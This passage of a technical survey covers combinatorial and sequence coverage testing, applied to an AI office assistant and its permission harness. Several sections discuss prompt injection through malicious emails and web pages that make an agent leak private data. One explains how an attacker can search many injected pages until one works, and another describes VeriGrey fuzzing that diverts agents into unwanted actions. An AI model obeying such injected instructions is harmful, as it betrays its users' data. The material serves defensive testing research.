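Testers have also questioned whether pairwise testing deserves its reputation. The best-known critique, *Pairwise Testing* (Bach and Schroeder, 2006), objects to its status as a "best practice". Bach calls combinatorial testing one of his favourite things but complains about the hype. Juvvala (2013), in *Pitfalls Of Pairwise Testing*, quotes Bach and Schroeder's advice to develop skill and take ownership instead of trusting best practice. As an example of what can go wrong, a tester writing on DevelopSense describes a troubled project on which he was planning tests when, he later thought, he should have been operating the product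 and watching what it did.

Experimental evidence also supports the critique. In *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*, Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004) planted faults in software and found no significant difference in how many faults covering arrays and random tests detected. The random tests covered nearly the same combinations as the arrays.

This is less surprising given that random suites also cover most value pairs. If the office assistant's tester picks nine configurations at random, each pair has a 1 − (8/9)⁹, or 65%, chance of appearing. The nine-row array covers every pair exactly once, but most arrays repeat many pairs, so a random suite of the same size comes closer to matching their coverage. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*, measured this for arrays from IPOG, the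 algorithm that adds one factor at a time. Random suites of equal size covered an average of 94% of all pairs for ten on/off factors and 82% for ten factors with ten values each.

Random testing needs many extra tests to cover the last few percent of pairs. On average, random suites had to be 3.9 times as large as the arrays to cover every pair. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also point out that some of the studies that favoured random testing used programs with mostly on/off factors, for which random tests do best. In one of the two programs that Schroeder and colleagues tested, 16 of 18 variables were on/off.

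Kuhn, Kacker and Lei ran their own comparison on a program that simulates a computer network. The program had 14 factors with about 31 million combinations, and they tested it for deadlocks, in which the simulated network gets stuck. The 28 pairwise tests found no deadlocks, while random suites of 28 tests found between 0.25 and 0.75 on average. With 161 tests, arrays of strength 3 and random suites did about equally well. With 752 tests, the array of strength 4 found 14 deadlocks, and the random suites found between 10 and 13 on average.

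Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that the random tests beat the pairwise ones because they covered more combinations of four and five values. If so, a very compact array could miss more failures, since fewer rows also contain fewer of the larger combinations. But the numbers are too small to show much. Deadlocks occurred in roughly 2% of the simulations, and at that rate even a set of 28 random configurations would include no deadlocks more than half the time. The study also used only one array per strength. It ran each array with five different amounts of network traffic, but the five results aren't independent because they came from the same configurations.

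### Running every configuration of JHipster

Most studies have no complete list of the system's faults to check a testing method against. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by testing all 26,256 valid configurations of JHipster, an open-source program that generates web applications. The configurations differ in options such as the database, the login method and the build tool.

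The work took eight person-months of preparation and 4,376 hours of computing time on 80 machines over four nights. The researchers generated, compiled and built the application for each configuration, and the build ran the tests that JHipster had generated. In total, 9,376 configurations (35.7%) failed. They then searched for combinations of options that always led to failure and found six that explained 99.1% of the failures. Five were pairs, such as the MariaDB database with the build tool Gradle, and the sixth was a combination of four options.

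These results support the interaction rule without relying on failure reports. Every configuration ran, so a fault could not go unnoticed just because its trigger was rare. Still, the study covers only six faults in one program. It also checked only whether applications could be built and pass their tests, so it would have missed an application that ran without errors but did the wrong thing.

Halin and colleagues used the complete list of faults to compare ways of sampling configurations. The table shows how many faults each method found with the same number of tests. The dissimilarity method selects configurations to be as different from one another as possible.

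| Tests | Strength of array | Found by array | Random, on average | Dissimilarity, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| 41 | 2 | 5 | 4.49 | 4.70 |
| 126 | 3 | 6 | 5.28 | 4.66 |
| 374 | 4 | 6 | 5.58 | 4.62 |

JHipster's developers had been using 12 configurations that they considered representative, and these found none of the six faults. Eight random configurations found about two. Random and pairwise tests differed by much less, about half a fault.

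The rarest fault shows why this difference arises. JHipster failed to compile whenever an application combined the MongoDB database with logins through social networks, but only 128 configurations combined the two. A random sample of 41 configurations has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of 374 has an 84% chance, while a pairwise array is certain to include one. The advantage of a pairwise array is therefore in finding faults caused by pairs that are rare among the valid configurations, since almost any varied sample will find the common faults.

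The array of strength 3 found the four-way fault by luck. It guarantees coverage only of triples, so another array of the same strength could have missed the fault. In *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, Czerwonka shows how much arrays of equal strength can differ. He generated 100 arrays of each strength for four Windows command-line tools and measured how many of the program's branches each array exercised. Arrays of higher strength generally exercised more branches and varied less. But for one text-search tool, 24 of the 100 arrays of strength 3 exercised fewer branches than the worst array of strength 2. For a file-comparison tool, the best array exercised 68% of branches at every strength from 2 to 5, so reaching the remaining branches presumably required factors or values missing from the model.

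### Few values, and few conditions at a time

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their claim to software whose factors have few discrete values and which does not depend on complex sequences of events. The claim also assumes that a trigger causes the failure every time and that nobody is deliberately looking for the combinations the tests left out. An agent's harness can meet most of these conditions at least in part, but the model often can't.

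Text makes the first condition hard to meet. In 2023, Garn, Kampel and Leithner addressed this by treating the words of a sentence as factors and their synonyms as values. For the office assistant, a request with four replaceable words and three synonyms for each would give 81 possible sentences, and nine of them are enough to cover every pair of synonyms. Garn and colleagues used the method to generate variants of yes-or-no questions from a benchmark, which they ran on two early language models, T5 and LLaMA. They assumed that synonyms leave the meaning unchanged, so they could use the known answer to the original question as the oracle for every variant.

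The experiment showed that pairwise methods can be applied to a model's input, but it left open whether pairs of words are the right thing to cover. The oracle is also less reliable for an agent, because a small change in wording can change the right action. "Share the file with Dana" may mean giving her access, while "send the file to Dana" means an email.

There is also reason to doubt that a model's failures involve as few factors as a program's. Programmers write conditions that compare one or two variables at a time, and usually only a handful of these must be met to reach a fault, which would explain why a few values are enough to trigger it. A language model has no such list of conditions and computes each word from everything in its input, so many weak influences can add up to a failure.

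Suppose a web page can have ten features, such as a company logo or the user's name, that each make an instruction on it slightly more convincing, and the assistant obeys the instruction if at least seven are present. This failure needs seven conditions, more than the rule allows for, yet it occurs in 176 of the 1,024 combinations, or 17%.

Six test pages are enough to cover all pairs of ten on/off features. The first page can have none of the features, and each feature can appear on a different set of three of the other five pages, since there are exactly ten such sets. Any two features then appear together on some page, each appears somewhere without the other, and the first page has neither. But each of the five pages has exactly six features, so the assistant passes every test. Six random pages would have a 68% chance of revealing the failure. Swapping "present" and "absent" on all six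 pages would also reveal it, because the first page would then have all ten features.

The example is invented, and how often models behave like this is an empirical question. But it shows that a failure can involve many factors without being rare. For text, it therefore makes sense to supplement a covering array with random variations.

### Order and chance

The second condition excludes much of what agents do. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that combinatorial testing may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. They mention the Mars Pathfinder, where a complex series of events blocked critical processes. A row of the office assistant's array fixes the settings but not the order of events. The assistant might read a malicious email, then open a confidential page and send out what it found there. If it reads the email after the page and never returns to the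 page, there may be nothing to leak. Both runs have the same settings, so they count as the same row. Testers can cover the order of events too, but that requires a different kind of array.

A covering array needs to include each combination only once, on the assumption that a combination that triggers a failure does so every time. Halin and colleagues made this assumption explicit in their analysis by counting a combination of options as the cause only if every configuration containing it failed. Even so, 2,325 configurations at first failed because of a network error on the test machines, and the researchers had to run them again. With an agent, chance also affects the behaviour under test. A combination of settings that raises the rate of unsafe actions from 2% to 30% is an important finding, but it would not meet the criterion of failing every time. A single run would miss it 70% of the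 time, so the tester has to run each row of the array more than once.

Smith and colleagues could control the planner's random choices by setting the seed. A tester often can't do this with a language model, and may also be unable to control other influences, such as server load. Ratliff and colleagues argue that in ordinary software, too, combinatorial tests can give high assurance of finding the harder bugs only if the indirect factors are present during testing.

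Chance also makes it harder to find out whether the interaction rule holds for agents. The counts for medical devices, browsers and the NASA system came from conventional software, so agents need their own. A researcher could start from a failed run and change one factor at a time to its value in a successful run. If the failure remains, that factor was not needed. For the missing list entry, changing the site or the channel makes no difference, while changing the account or the permission mode removes the failure. But if the assistant sends mail in only half its runs, the failure may disappear after an unrelated change, making the count of factors too high. The researcher has to compare failure rates over many runs and decide how large a difference is needed to count a factor as a condition.

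### When somebody is looking for the gap

The evidence for the interaction rule concerns faults that programmers made by accident and that users or testers ran into. For such faults, a gap in the tests is tolerable if the missing combinations seldom occur. But an attacker can choose a rare combination deliberately. If each factor has three values, a failure that needs six particular values occurs on average in one of 729 random runs, but in every run if an attacker can set all six.

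Attackers usually control only some of the factors. Someone who sends the office assistant a malicious email chooses the email's contents but not the user's permission mode. The attacker can still reach users with a vulnerable configuration by sending the same email to thousands of people. For example, the nine-run array left out the combination of a shop, the "never ask" mode and text that arrives by email. If all configurations were equally common, one user in 27 would have that combination, and the attack could succeed against those users.

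Wording gives an attacker even more to vary. If one in 20 pages with hidden instructions misleads the assistant, a tester who tries three random pages will probably miss the problem, but an attacker who can experiment with the same assistant can try many more. After 100 different pages, the attacker has an over 99% chance of having found at least one that works, and then uses that page every time. The share of combinations that the tests covered is a poor measure of this risk, because the attacker doesn't draw the page from the same distribution as the tester.

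Covering arrays are more useful against attackers where the harness determines the outcome. For example, whether an email needs approval depends on the permission mode, the account and the name of the tool. Permission mode, account and channel have only 27 combinations, so a tester can try all of them by replacing the model with a scripted "send mail" call. If the harness requires approval wherever it should, no wording on a web page can change that result, as long as the harness's check doesn't depend on text the model has written.

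## Covering the order of actions

A covering array fixes the settings of each run but not the order of events. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) points out that testers who use one assume that order has no effect on which faults a test can reveal. This assumption fails for device drivers and graphical interfaces, which often process an event differently depending on what came before. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo excluded complex event sequences from their claim that a few conditions trigger most failures. An agent's events are its tool calls, and their order can determine whether a run is safe.

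### Every order of a few events

*Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) introduced the sequence covering array, a set of tests for systems in which the order of events matters. Each test is a permutation of the events, so every event occurs exactly once. In an array of strength t, every possible order of any t events appears in at least one test, possibly with other events in between.

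Kuhn and colleagues chose this definition because a failure often depends on whether one event has already happened, regardless of whether other events came in between. For example, a device might fail to connect only if another device is already connected. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* describes this as the general pattern in failure reports that involved sequences, but gives no counts.

Two tests are enough to cover every order of two events. The tester lists the events in any order for one test and reverses the list for the other. Whichever of two events comes first in the original list comes second in the reversed one. For the office assistant's five tools, the two tests could be:

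- search, open page, read mail, write file, send mail
- send mail, write file, read mail, open page, search

Together, these lists contain all 20 ordered pairs of different tools. They would expose a harness that lets the assistant send mail without approval at any time after it has read private mail. But suppose the harness sets a marker when the assistant reads private mail and requires approval to send mail while the marker is set, but opening a web page clears the marker by mistake. This failure occurs only when the assistant reads mail, then opens a page, then sends mail. In the original list the assistant opens the page before it reads mail, and in the reversed list it sends mail before it reads any, so both tests pass.

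The eight tests below cover all 60 orders of three tools. They use an array that NIST publishes for five events.

| Test | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 | Call 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | open page | read mail | write file | send mail |
| 2 | send mail | write file | read mail | open page | search |
| 3 | open page | search | send mail | write file | read mail |
| 4 | read mail | send mail | search | open page | write file |
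| 5 | write file | send mail | search | open page | read mail |
| 6 | read mail | write file | open page | search | send mail |
| 7 | search | send mail | read mail | write file | open page |
| 8 | open page | write file | read mail | send mail | search |

Only test 6 reveals the cleared marker. Three events have six orders, so an array of strength 3 needs at least six tests. *Sequence Covering Arrays* (Chee, Colbourn and colleagues, 2013) cites a proof that six tests are enough only when there are four events or fewer, so five tools need at least seven.

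Kuhn and colleagues published these sizes:

| Events | All orders | Tests for three-event orders | Tests for four-event orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 8 | 29 |
| 6 | 720 | 10 | 38 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 72 |
| 20 | about 2 × 10¹⁸ | 22 | 134 |
| 80 | about 7 × 10¹¹⁸ | 42 | 264 |

The sizes grow slowly because a random permutation contains any given order of t events with probability 1/t!, however many other events there are. The averaging argument for ordinary covering arrays therefore gives a logarithmic bound here too. For 80 events and strength 3, the bound guarantees that an array of 72 tests exists, and Kuhn and colleagues' program found one with 42. The program generates many random permutations and keeps the one that covers the most missing orders. It then adds the reverse of that permutation, which always covers just as many missing orders.

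The method came out of work on a US Air Force system. An operator starts a laptop, opens an application, runs a scan and connects five peripherals. These eight steps can be ordered in 40,320 ways, about 7,000 of which are valid and meaningfully different, and each test requires someone to plug in the devices by hand. The team left out the start-up step and generated 12 tests for the other seven. Six of these tests ran the scan before opening the application, which is impossible. The team repaired two of them by swapping adjacent steps and replaced each of the other four with two or more valid variants, so the final plan in *Efficient Methods for Interoperability Testing Using Event Sequences* has 18 tests. The tests found several errors that no order of two steps could explain. The system is confidential, and the team published neither the number of errors nor a comparison with random orders.

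Repairing tests by hand can remove an order that no other test contains, so the tester has to recount the coverage afterwards. Later methods take the restrictions into account from the start. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes arrays whose tests obey constraints on order and can vary in length. In *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022), the tester uses automata, small state machines that recognise particular patterns of events, to define what the tests should cover.

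### Covering consecutive calls

Some failures occur only when one particular call directly follows another. Suppose the "search" tool leaves its results in a temporary buffer, which the next call clears. If that next call is "write file", the harness mistakenly writes the old results into the file. The eight tests miss this fault because none has a file write directly after a search. They contain 14 of the 25 possible pairs of consecutive calls. Five of the 11 missing pairs are repeats, such as two searches in a row, which a permutation can't contain.

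A single walk of 26 calls contains all 25 pairs. If the tools have the numbers 1 to 5 in the order of test 1, one such walk is:

1 1 2 1 3 1 4 1 5 2 2 3 2 4 2 5 3 3 4 3 5 4 4 5 5 1

Every call after the first completes a new pair, so no shorter walk could contain every pair. Mathematicians call this kind of arrangement a de Bruijn sequence. The shortest walk that contains every possible run of s consecutive calls to k tools has kˢ + s − 1 calls, so covering all 125 triples of the assistant's five tools takes 127 calls. This criterion resembles covering the transitions of a state model, except that the list of sequences to cover comes from the tool names alone.

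Covering every triple of consecutive calls takes many calls when there are many tools. With 20 tools, a walk through all triples has 8,002 calls. The sequence covering array for 20 events has 22 tests of 20 calls each, or 440 calls.

A long walk is also a weak test for calls that come too early. Suppose the harness loads the address book when the assistant first reads mail, and any attempt to send mail before that crashes. The walk reads mail at its fifth call and first sends mail at its ninth, so it misses the crash. Four of the eight permutations would trigger it. The tester can also cut the walk into five runs of six calls, each starting with the call that ended the previous run, so that no pair is lost. The second run, "search, write file, search, send mail, open page, open page", triggers the crash because it sends mail without having read any.

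### Orders of settings across runs

Order can also matter between runs if something persists from one to the next, such as the assistant's memory or its files. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) extends covering arrays to this case. In one of its examples, six tests of a file system cover every pair of on/off settings. The system fails only if one test fills the file from the start and a later one tries to write at the end. In the array's original order, the write at the end comes first, so the failure appears only when these two tests are swapped.

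Kuhn and colleagues prove that a series of tests contains every order of s value combinations if and only if it contains s complete covering arrays in succession. The s arrays are enough because the first combination appears somewhere in the first array, the second somewhere in the second array, and so on.

The tester of the office assistant can therefore run the nine-row array twice. These 18 runs contain all 54 · 54 = 2,916 ordered sequences of two value pairs. In one of these sequences, a guest's run that reads an email comes before an administrator's run in the mode "ask before risky ones". This order would matter if an instruction in the email stayed in the assistant's memory. A single pass through the array misses it, because the only row that combines a guest with email (row 9) comes after the only row that combines an administrator with that mode (row 2).

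Covering every pair of consecutive combinations takes more runs. Kuhn and colleagues arrange the row numbers of the array in a de Bruijn sequence, which gives 9² + 1 = 82 runs for the assistant. They illustrate the criterion with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One fault appeared only if the operator selected X-rays by mistake, changed to electrons and started the beam within eight seconds. Tests could include this sequence only if the delay was one of their factors. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they knew about the flaw when they designed the example.

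### When the agent issues the events

All these methods assume that the tester issues the events. When testing the harness and the tools, the tester can do this by replacing the model with a script that makes calls in any order. But finding useful sequences across large collections of tools "remains an open problem", according to *ToFu* (2026). *ToFu* tests agents' tools by fuzzing, which means running them on large numbers of generated inputs, but it handles one tool at a time. Some bugs need several valid calls in sequence, such as a call that creates a resource followed by one that deletes it.

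With the real model in place, the tester can give the assistant a task but can't make it follow test 6. The model selects the calls, repeats some and determines when the run ends. Short runs also cover few orders, since a run of three calls contains at most one order of three tools, compared with ten in a permutation of all five. Even the hard tasks in Yagubyan's experiment averaged about three calls. If all runs were that short, covering the 60 orders would take at least 60 runs instead of eight.

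After the runs, the tester can count the orders that occurred. *AgentAssay* computes a measure of path coverage from records of runs. Kahani and Bagherzadeh also use such records, but their 403 obligations concern single agents, tool uses and hand-offs, not the order of calls. A low count is hard to interpret because the model may never produce the missing orders, or the tasks may have given it no reason to. To find out which, the tester has to steer the agent along an intended route.

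### Writing a task that needs the sequence

The most direct way to steer the assistant toward a particular order of actions is to state that order in the task, as in "Read my mail, then open the project page, then send Dana a summary." This shows whether the assistant handles that order safely, but not whether it would choose that order itself.

A less obvious way is to start from the sequence and work back to the task. *Agent-World* (2026) takes a random walk through a graph of connected tools, has a language model check and refine the resulting sequence, and then generates a task description for it. In *ToolSpace* (2026), the descriptions omit tool names and call order. Since an agent might solve such a task in several ways, *ToolSpace* checks the final state, some intermediate states and the required results instead of comparing the run with a reference answer. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) requires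 every task to have one coherent goal that can't be reached without all the functions in the sequence. A second language model plays the user, reveals information gradually and never mentions functions.

For the office assistant, such a task might be "Tell Dana whether the project page confirms the deadline in Sam's email." The assistant has to read mail, open a page and send mail, probably in that order. But it could open the page first, so making the request more natural gives the tester less control over the order. Many sequences, including the 26-call walk, also don't correspond to anything a user would ask for.

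*Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines the backward method with a coverage criterion. Its tool, StateGen, tests whether a language model can write a program that makes several dependent calls to an API, a set of functions that software offers to other programs. The model writes the whole program at once, so its situation is simpler than that of an agent that sees each result before choosing its next call.

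StateGen first builds a correct program, one call at a time. At each step, it works out which calls are valid in the current state and pairs each one with the earlier calls that last affected the data it would use. It chooses a call that creates a new pair if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random, favouring rare pairs. For the office assistant, "search" and "open page" would form a pair if the page came from the search results, even if the assistant wrote a file in between. Pairing calls by the data they share suits data leaks better than pairing them by order alone, because sending mail after reading private mail is harmless unless the new email contains something private.

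Next, StateGen may add an if-else branch. Two agents running on GPT-4.1 turn the program into plain-language instructions, which one writes and the other criticises. StateGen also runs the program to record what a correct answer should produce. Huang and colleagues generated 60 programs for each of three sets of functions, and each route through a program contained five calls. They checked all 180 programs by hand, rejected 27 and kept 120 as a benchmark.

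Huang and colleagues compared StateGen with a version that had no preference for new pairs, and with GPT-4.1 writing programs directly from the documentation. They measured the share of all possible pairs of consecutive calls that appeared in the programs. StateGen's coverage rose fastest, and GPT-4.1 covered much less than either version of StateGen. They show these results as curves and give no percentages. The comparison measures only how varied the tests are. GPT-4.1, the best of five models, passed 56% of the benchmark, but nobody ran the models on tests from the version without that preference, so we don't know whether covering more pairs finds more failures.

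StateGen tightly controls the order of actions, but this makes its instructions somewhat less realistic. They mostly follow the program step by step and average 717 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 77 to 282 in the four other benchmarks that Huang and colleagues examined.

### Preparing the starting state

A tester can also change what the agent finds when it starts. An unanswered email from Dana gives the assistant a reason to send an email after reading one, and a search that times out may lead it to search again. *ToolSpace* stores a snapshot of the starting state with each task. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) starts its tests with memories saved from long earlier conversations.

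The agent still chooses every call, so the test is about as realistic as its starting state. A state made by hand may lack traces that real events would have left. Suppose the tester puts private text into the assistant's context without a "read mail" call. The harness never sets its marker, so the assistant sends the text without approval, and the tester records a failure that could not happen this way in real use.

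The tester also has complete control over the order of items in the starting state, such as emails in an inbox, so sequence covering arrays apply directly. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used one to rearrange the answers to multiple-choice questions. Four answers have 24 possible orders, and six of these cover every order of any three answers. Across these six orders, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, changed its answer at least once on 21% to 98% of the questions, depending on the subject. For four of the eight subjects, the researchers also tried all 24 orders. Testing with the six had found 78% to 100% of the questions on which any order changed the model's answer.

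Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not try any random orders, so these figures don't show that the array was better than six random orders. They also noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order, so some of the changes may have been due to chance.

### Replaying the start of a recorded run

Some routes are too rare for tasks and prepared states to produce reliably. Rerunning a task that once produced such a route seldom reproduces it because, as *Chronicle* (2026) explains, model outputs vary, outside data changes and retries alter the number of steps. If the original run was recorded, the tester can replay its beginning instead. The harness returns the recorded outputs and results up to a chosen point, and the agent continues live from there. *Chronicle*'s full replay reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times without calling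 the model.

Replay can save many runs. Suppose that in 5% of runs the assistant reads private mail and then opens a web page, and that in 10% of those runs it goes on to send mail that nobody asked for. The whole sequence occurs in one of every 200 ordinary runs on average. If every run starts by replaying the actions up to the opened page, it occurs in one of every ten. That 10% is the failure rate after the page is opened, so the tester has to multiply it by 5% to get the rate in ordinary use.

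The replay must restore the environment as well as the conversation. *SPROUT* (2026) continues only from points where a saved file system and the recorded conversation match. *ControlScope* (2026) compares the function names, arguments, results and final files of a replay with the record, after adjusting for file times. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) places other models at a decision point in a recorded run, but first replays one step past that point to confirm that the result matches the record. Running processes and tool sessions are harder to restore. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026) contain files and the visible conversation but leave these out, so the office assistant might be missing an open login.

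After the chosen point, chance affects the run again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) guarantees only the reconstructed part and warns that everything after it may differ from the original. This complicates comparisons such as the one in *TraceGraph* (2026), which continued from identical states in three ways: unchanged, with more randomness, and with a note diagnosing the problem. In *RippleCP*, the difference between two matched runs could change sign on repetition. A tester therefore needs several continuations of each kind.

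A recording of the agent being tested shows a situation that the agent can actually reach. If the recording comes from another model, or the tester wrote it, the agent has to continue a history that it might never have produced. A failure may then reveal a weakness that ordinary use would not expose.

### Searching with feedback

A tester with no particular sequence in mind can search for new ones, as greybox fuzzing does for ordinary programs. It varies inputs at random, records which branches of the program each input exercises, and keeps the inputs that reach new branches so it can vary them further.

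Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriGrey* that branches are a poor signal for agents, because the harness may run the same code whether the model reads a file or changes one. VeriGrey, which tests whether outside text can divert an agent from its user's task, uses the sequence of tool calls instead. A wrapper around each tool records the tool's name and arguments. VeriGrey keeps an input if it produces a sequence that no earlier run produced. When it returns to that input, it creates one variation if the run used a new tool, one if it included a new transition between tools and one if the whole sequence was new.

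Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tools. For each of 97 user tasks, VeriGrey had up to 100 runs to get the agent to carry out a set of unwanted actions. The baseline was a fuzzer that ignores tool calls, keeps every input and varies each one once. The table shows the percentage of unwanted actions that each version triggered at least once when the agent ran on GPT-4.1.

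| Version | All | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.7 | 55.2 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| VeriGrey without feedback | 59.6 | 79.1 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| VeriGrey | 70.7 | 88.1 | 30.1 | 43.3 |

VeriGrey also beat the baseline with two other models, by 10.6 and 14.1 percentage points. Because the baseline also writes its variations differently, only the middle row isolates the effect of the feedback, which accounts for 11.1 of the 33 points gained with GPT-4.1. The feedback mattered most for the hard actions, which involve more steps or more sensitive operations. This may be because an input can get the agent to make the first of several necessary calls but not the rest. VeriGrey keeps such an input and builds on it, while a search that checks only for final success would treat it like any other failure.

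However, a new sequence may not be caused by the new input, since an agent's calls vary between runs of the same test. Because the record includes arguments, two runs that differ only in the wording of an email can also count as different sequences. Testers could repeat a promising input before keeping it, but would then try fewer inputs within the same 100 runs.

A search for test inputs can also favour those that reach memory entries no earlier input had reached. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* does this in one of its baselines for finding inputs that make agents misuse what they remember.

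Of the four ways of steering, a search with feedback gives the tester the least control over realism. After many rounds of selection, the inputs may not resemble anything an ordinary user would write or an ordinary web page would contain. This is acceptable when testing for attacks, since an attacker can search in the same way. But the share of inputs that cause a failure depends on how well the search works, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent fails in normal use.

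## Branch and path coverage, in programs and in agent harnesses

Greybox fuzzers use branches to decide which inputs to keep. Testers also use them more simply, to find code that their tests have never run. In the aviation process described in a NASA tutorial (2001), engineers first write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or the code does something that isn't in the requirements.

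### Statements, branches and paths

A control-flow graph is a map of the routes through a program. Each node is a block of statements that always run together, and each edge is a possible step from one block to the next. A path is a complete route from the entry to the exit. A decision is a point where the route can split, and each of its outcomes is a branch.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, while branch coverage requires them to exercise every outcome of every decision. Branch coverage implies statement coverage, because every statement lies either on some branch or on a stretch that every run passes through. Statement coverage doesn't imply branch coverage, because a decision may have no code on one side. Suppose the office assistant's harness opens a log entry only if the tool is permitted, but closes the entry in every case. One test with a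 permitted tool runs every statement. Branch coverage also requires a test with a forbidden tool, which would reveal that the harness crashes when it tries to close an entry it never opened.

Branch coverage still leaves most combinations of outcomes untested. Ten independent yes/no decisions in a row have 20 branches and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Two tests cover all the branches, one with every answer "yes" and one with every answer "no". If a fault needs a "yes" at the third decision and a "no" at the seventh, 256 paths trigger it, but neither test takes any of them. This is an interaction fault between decisions instead of settings. If the tester can choose every answer freely, the six tests that cover all pairs of ten on/off factors will find it.

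Basis-path coverage, which Thomas McCabe proposed in the 1970s, lies between these extremes. It requires a largest possible set of linearly independent paths. For a graph with E edges and N nodes, this set has E − N + 2 paths. Ten decisions with a block of code on each side give 40 edges and 31 nodes, so there are 11 basis paths. The tester can use the path with ten "no" answers and the ten paths with exactly one "yes". Every other path is a combination of these 11 when each path is represented by how often it uses each edge. For example, the path with "yes" at only the first two decisions equals the path with only the first "yes", plus the path with only the second, minus the path with none. However, a fault that needs both "yes" answers appears on none of the 11.

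Prime-path coverage requires tests that together run every prime path, which is a simple path that isn't part of a longer simple path. A simple path visits no node twice, except that it may end where it began. In a program without loops, the prime paths are the complete paths.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that, when a decision combines several conditions, each condition affects the outcome on its own.

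| Criterion | What the tests must exercise | Tests for the ten decisions | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | every statement | 2 | – |
| Branch | every outcome of every decision | 2 | statement |
| MC/DC | every condition's own effect on its decision | 2 | branch |
| Basis path | a full set of independent paths | 11 | branch |
| Prime path | every prime path | 1,024 | branch |
| Full path | every path | 1,024 | basis path, prime path |

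MC/DC needs only two tests here because each decision has a single condition. Full path coverage doesn't imply MC/DC, since a decision with many conditions may be one node with two outgoing edges.

### Loops and infeasible paths

An agent's harness runs in a loop, with one pass for each tool call. If the office assistant's harness has a separate branch for each of the five tools and ends every run after at most ten calls, the loop alone has 5⁰ + 5¹ + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,031 paths. Without a limit on the number of calls, there are infinitely many.

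A single pass through a simple loop covers both of its branches, since the program enters the loop once and leaves it once. Prime-path coverage requires more, but the number of paths to cover is still finite. For a loop whose body is one block, two tests are enough, one that skips the loop and one that runs the body twice. The second pass is needed because one of the prime paths leads from the body through the loop's check and back to the body. Running the body twice can expose faults such as search results left over from the previous call, but not a fault that appears only on the fiftieth pass, when the model's context is nearly full.

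Some paths in the graph can never be executed. The SWEN90006 course notes *Coverage-Based Testing* define a path as feasible if at least one input can force the program to take it. Suppose the harness checks whether the mode is "never ask" before it shows a prompt, and checks again before it writes the log. The two decisions give four paths, but only two are feasible if the mode can't change between the checks. If all ten decisions in the earlier example tested the same setting, only two of the 1,024 paths would be feasible.

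No algorithm can identify every infeasible path in every program, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A tester who has covered 90% of the paths therefore can't always tell which of the remaining paths can be executed.

### Four tests for a permission guard

Suppose the office assistant's harness stops a tool call whenever "(risky and not approved) or blocked" is true. A call is risky if its tool is on the risky list, approved if the user has agreed to it, and blocked if a rule forbids the tool outright. The three conditions have eight combinations, which we can write as three digits in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, 100 is a risky call that the user has not approved and no rule forbids.

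The tests 100 and 000 cover both branches, since the harness stops the first call and allows the second. But they would also pass if the harness ignored approvals and stopped every risky call.

MC/DC requires an independence pair for each condition. Lee (2025), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases*, defines it as two tests x and y that differ in condition i, agree in all other conditions and give different outcomes F(x) and F(y). The guard has these pairs:

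- risky: 100 (stopped) and 000 (allowed)
- approved: 100 (stopped) and 110 (allowed)
- blocked: 001 (stopped) and 000 (allowed)

Because the pairs share tests, the four tests 100, 000, 110 and 001 are enough, and no smaller set would work. We can represent each test as a point and each independence pair as a line between two points. Each line changes a different condition. The lines can't form a closed loop, because returning to the starting test would require a second line that changes the same condition back. N lines without a loop connect at least N + 1 points, so N conditions need at least N + 1 tests. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for testing every combination.

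Lee gives an algorithm that reaches this minimum for any decision in which no condition occurs twice. Repeated conditions are rare in aviation software, where an analysis that Lee cites found them in only 70 of 20,256 decisions. In a decision such as "(A and B) or (A and C)", no test can change the first A without changing the second. A looser form, masking MC/DC, lets other conditions change between the two tests, as long as changing only the condition being tested would reverse the outcome of each.

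The aviation guidance DO-178B requires MC/DC only for level A software, the most critical kind. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends it where running all 2ᴺ combinations of N conditions is impractical. For a guard with three conditions, running all eight combinations is easy and finds faults that four tests can miss. The table compares three small test sets on five faulty versions of the guard. The pairwise set is 000, 011, 101 and 110.

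| Fault | What the harness checks instead | 100 and 000 | MC/DC set | Pairwise set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval check | blocked | found | found | missed |
| Approvals ignored | risky or blocked | missed | found | found |
| Every tool treated as risky | not approved or blocked | found | found | found |
| Blocks ignored | risky and not approved | missed | found | found |
| Approval overrides a block | not approved and (risky or blocked) | missed | missed | found |

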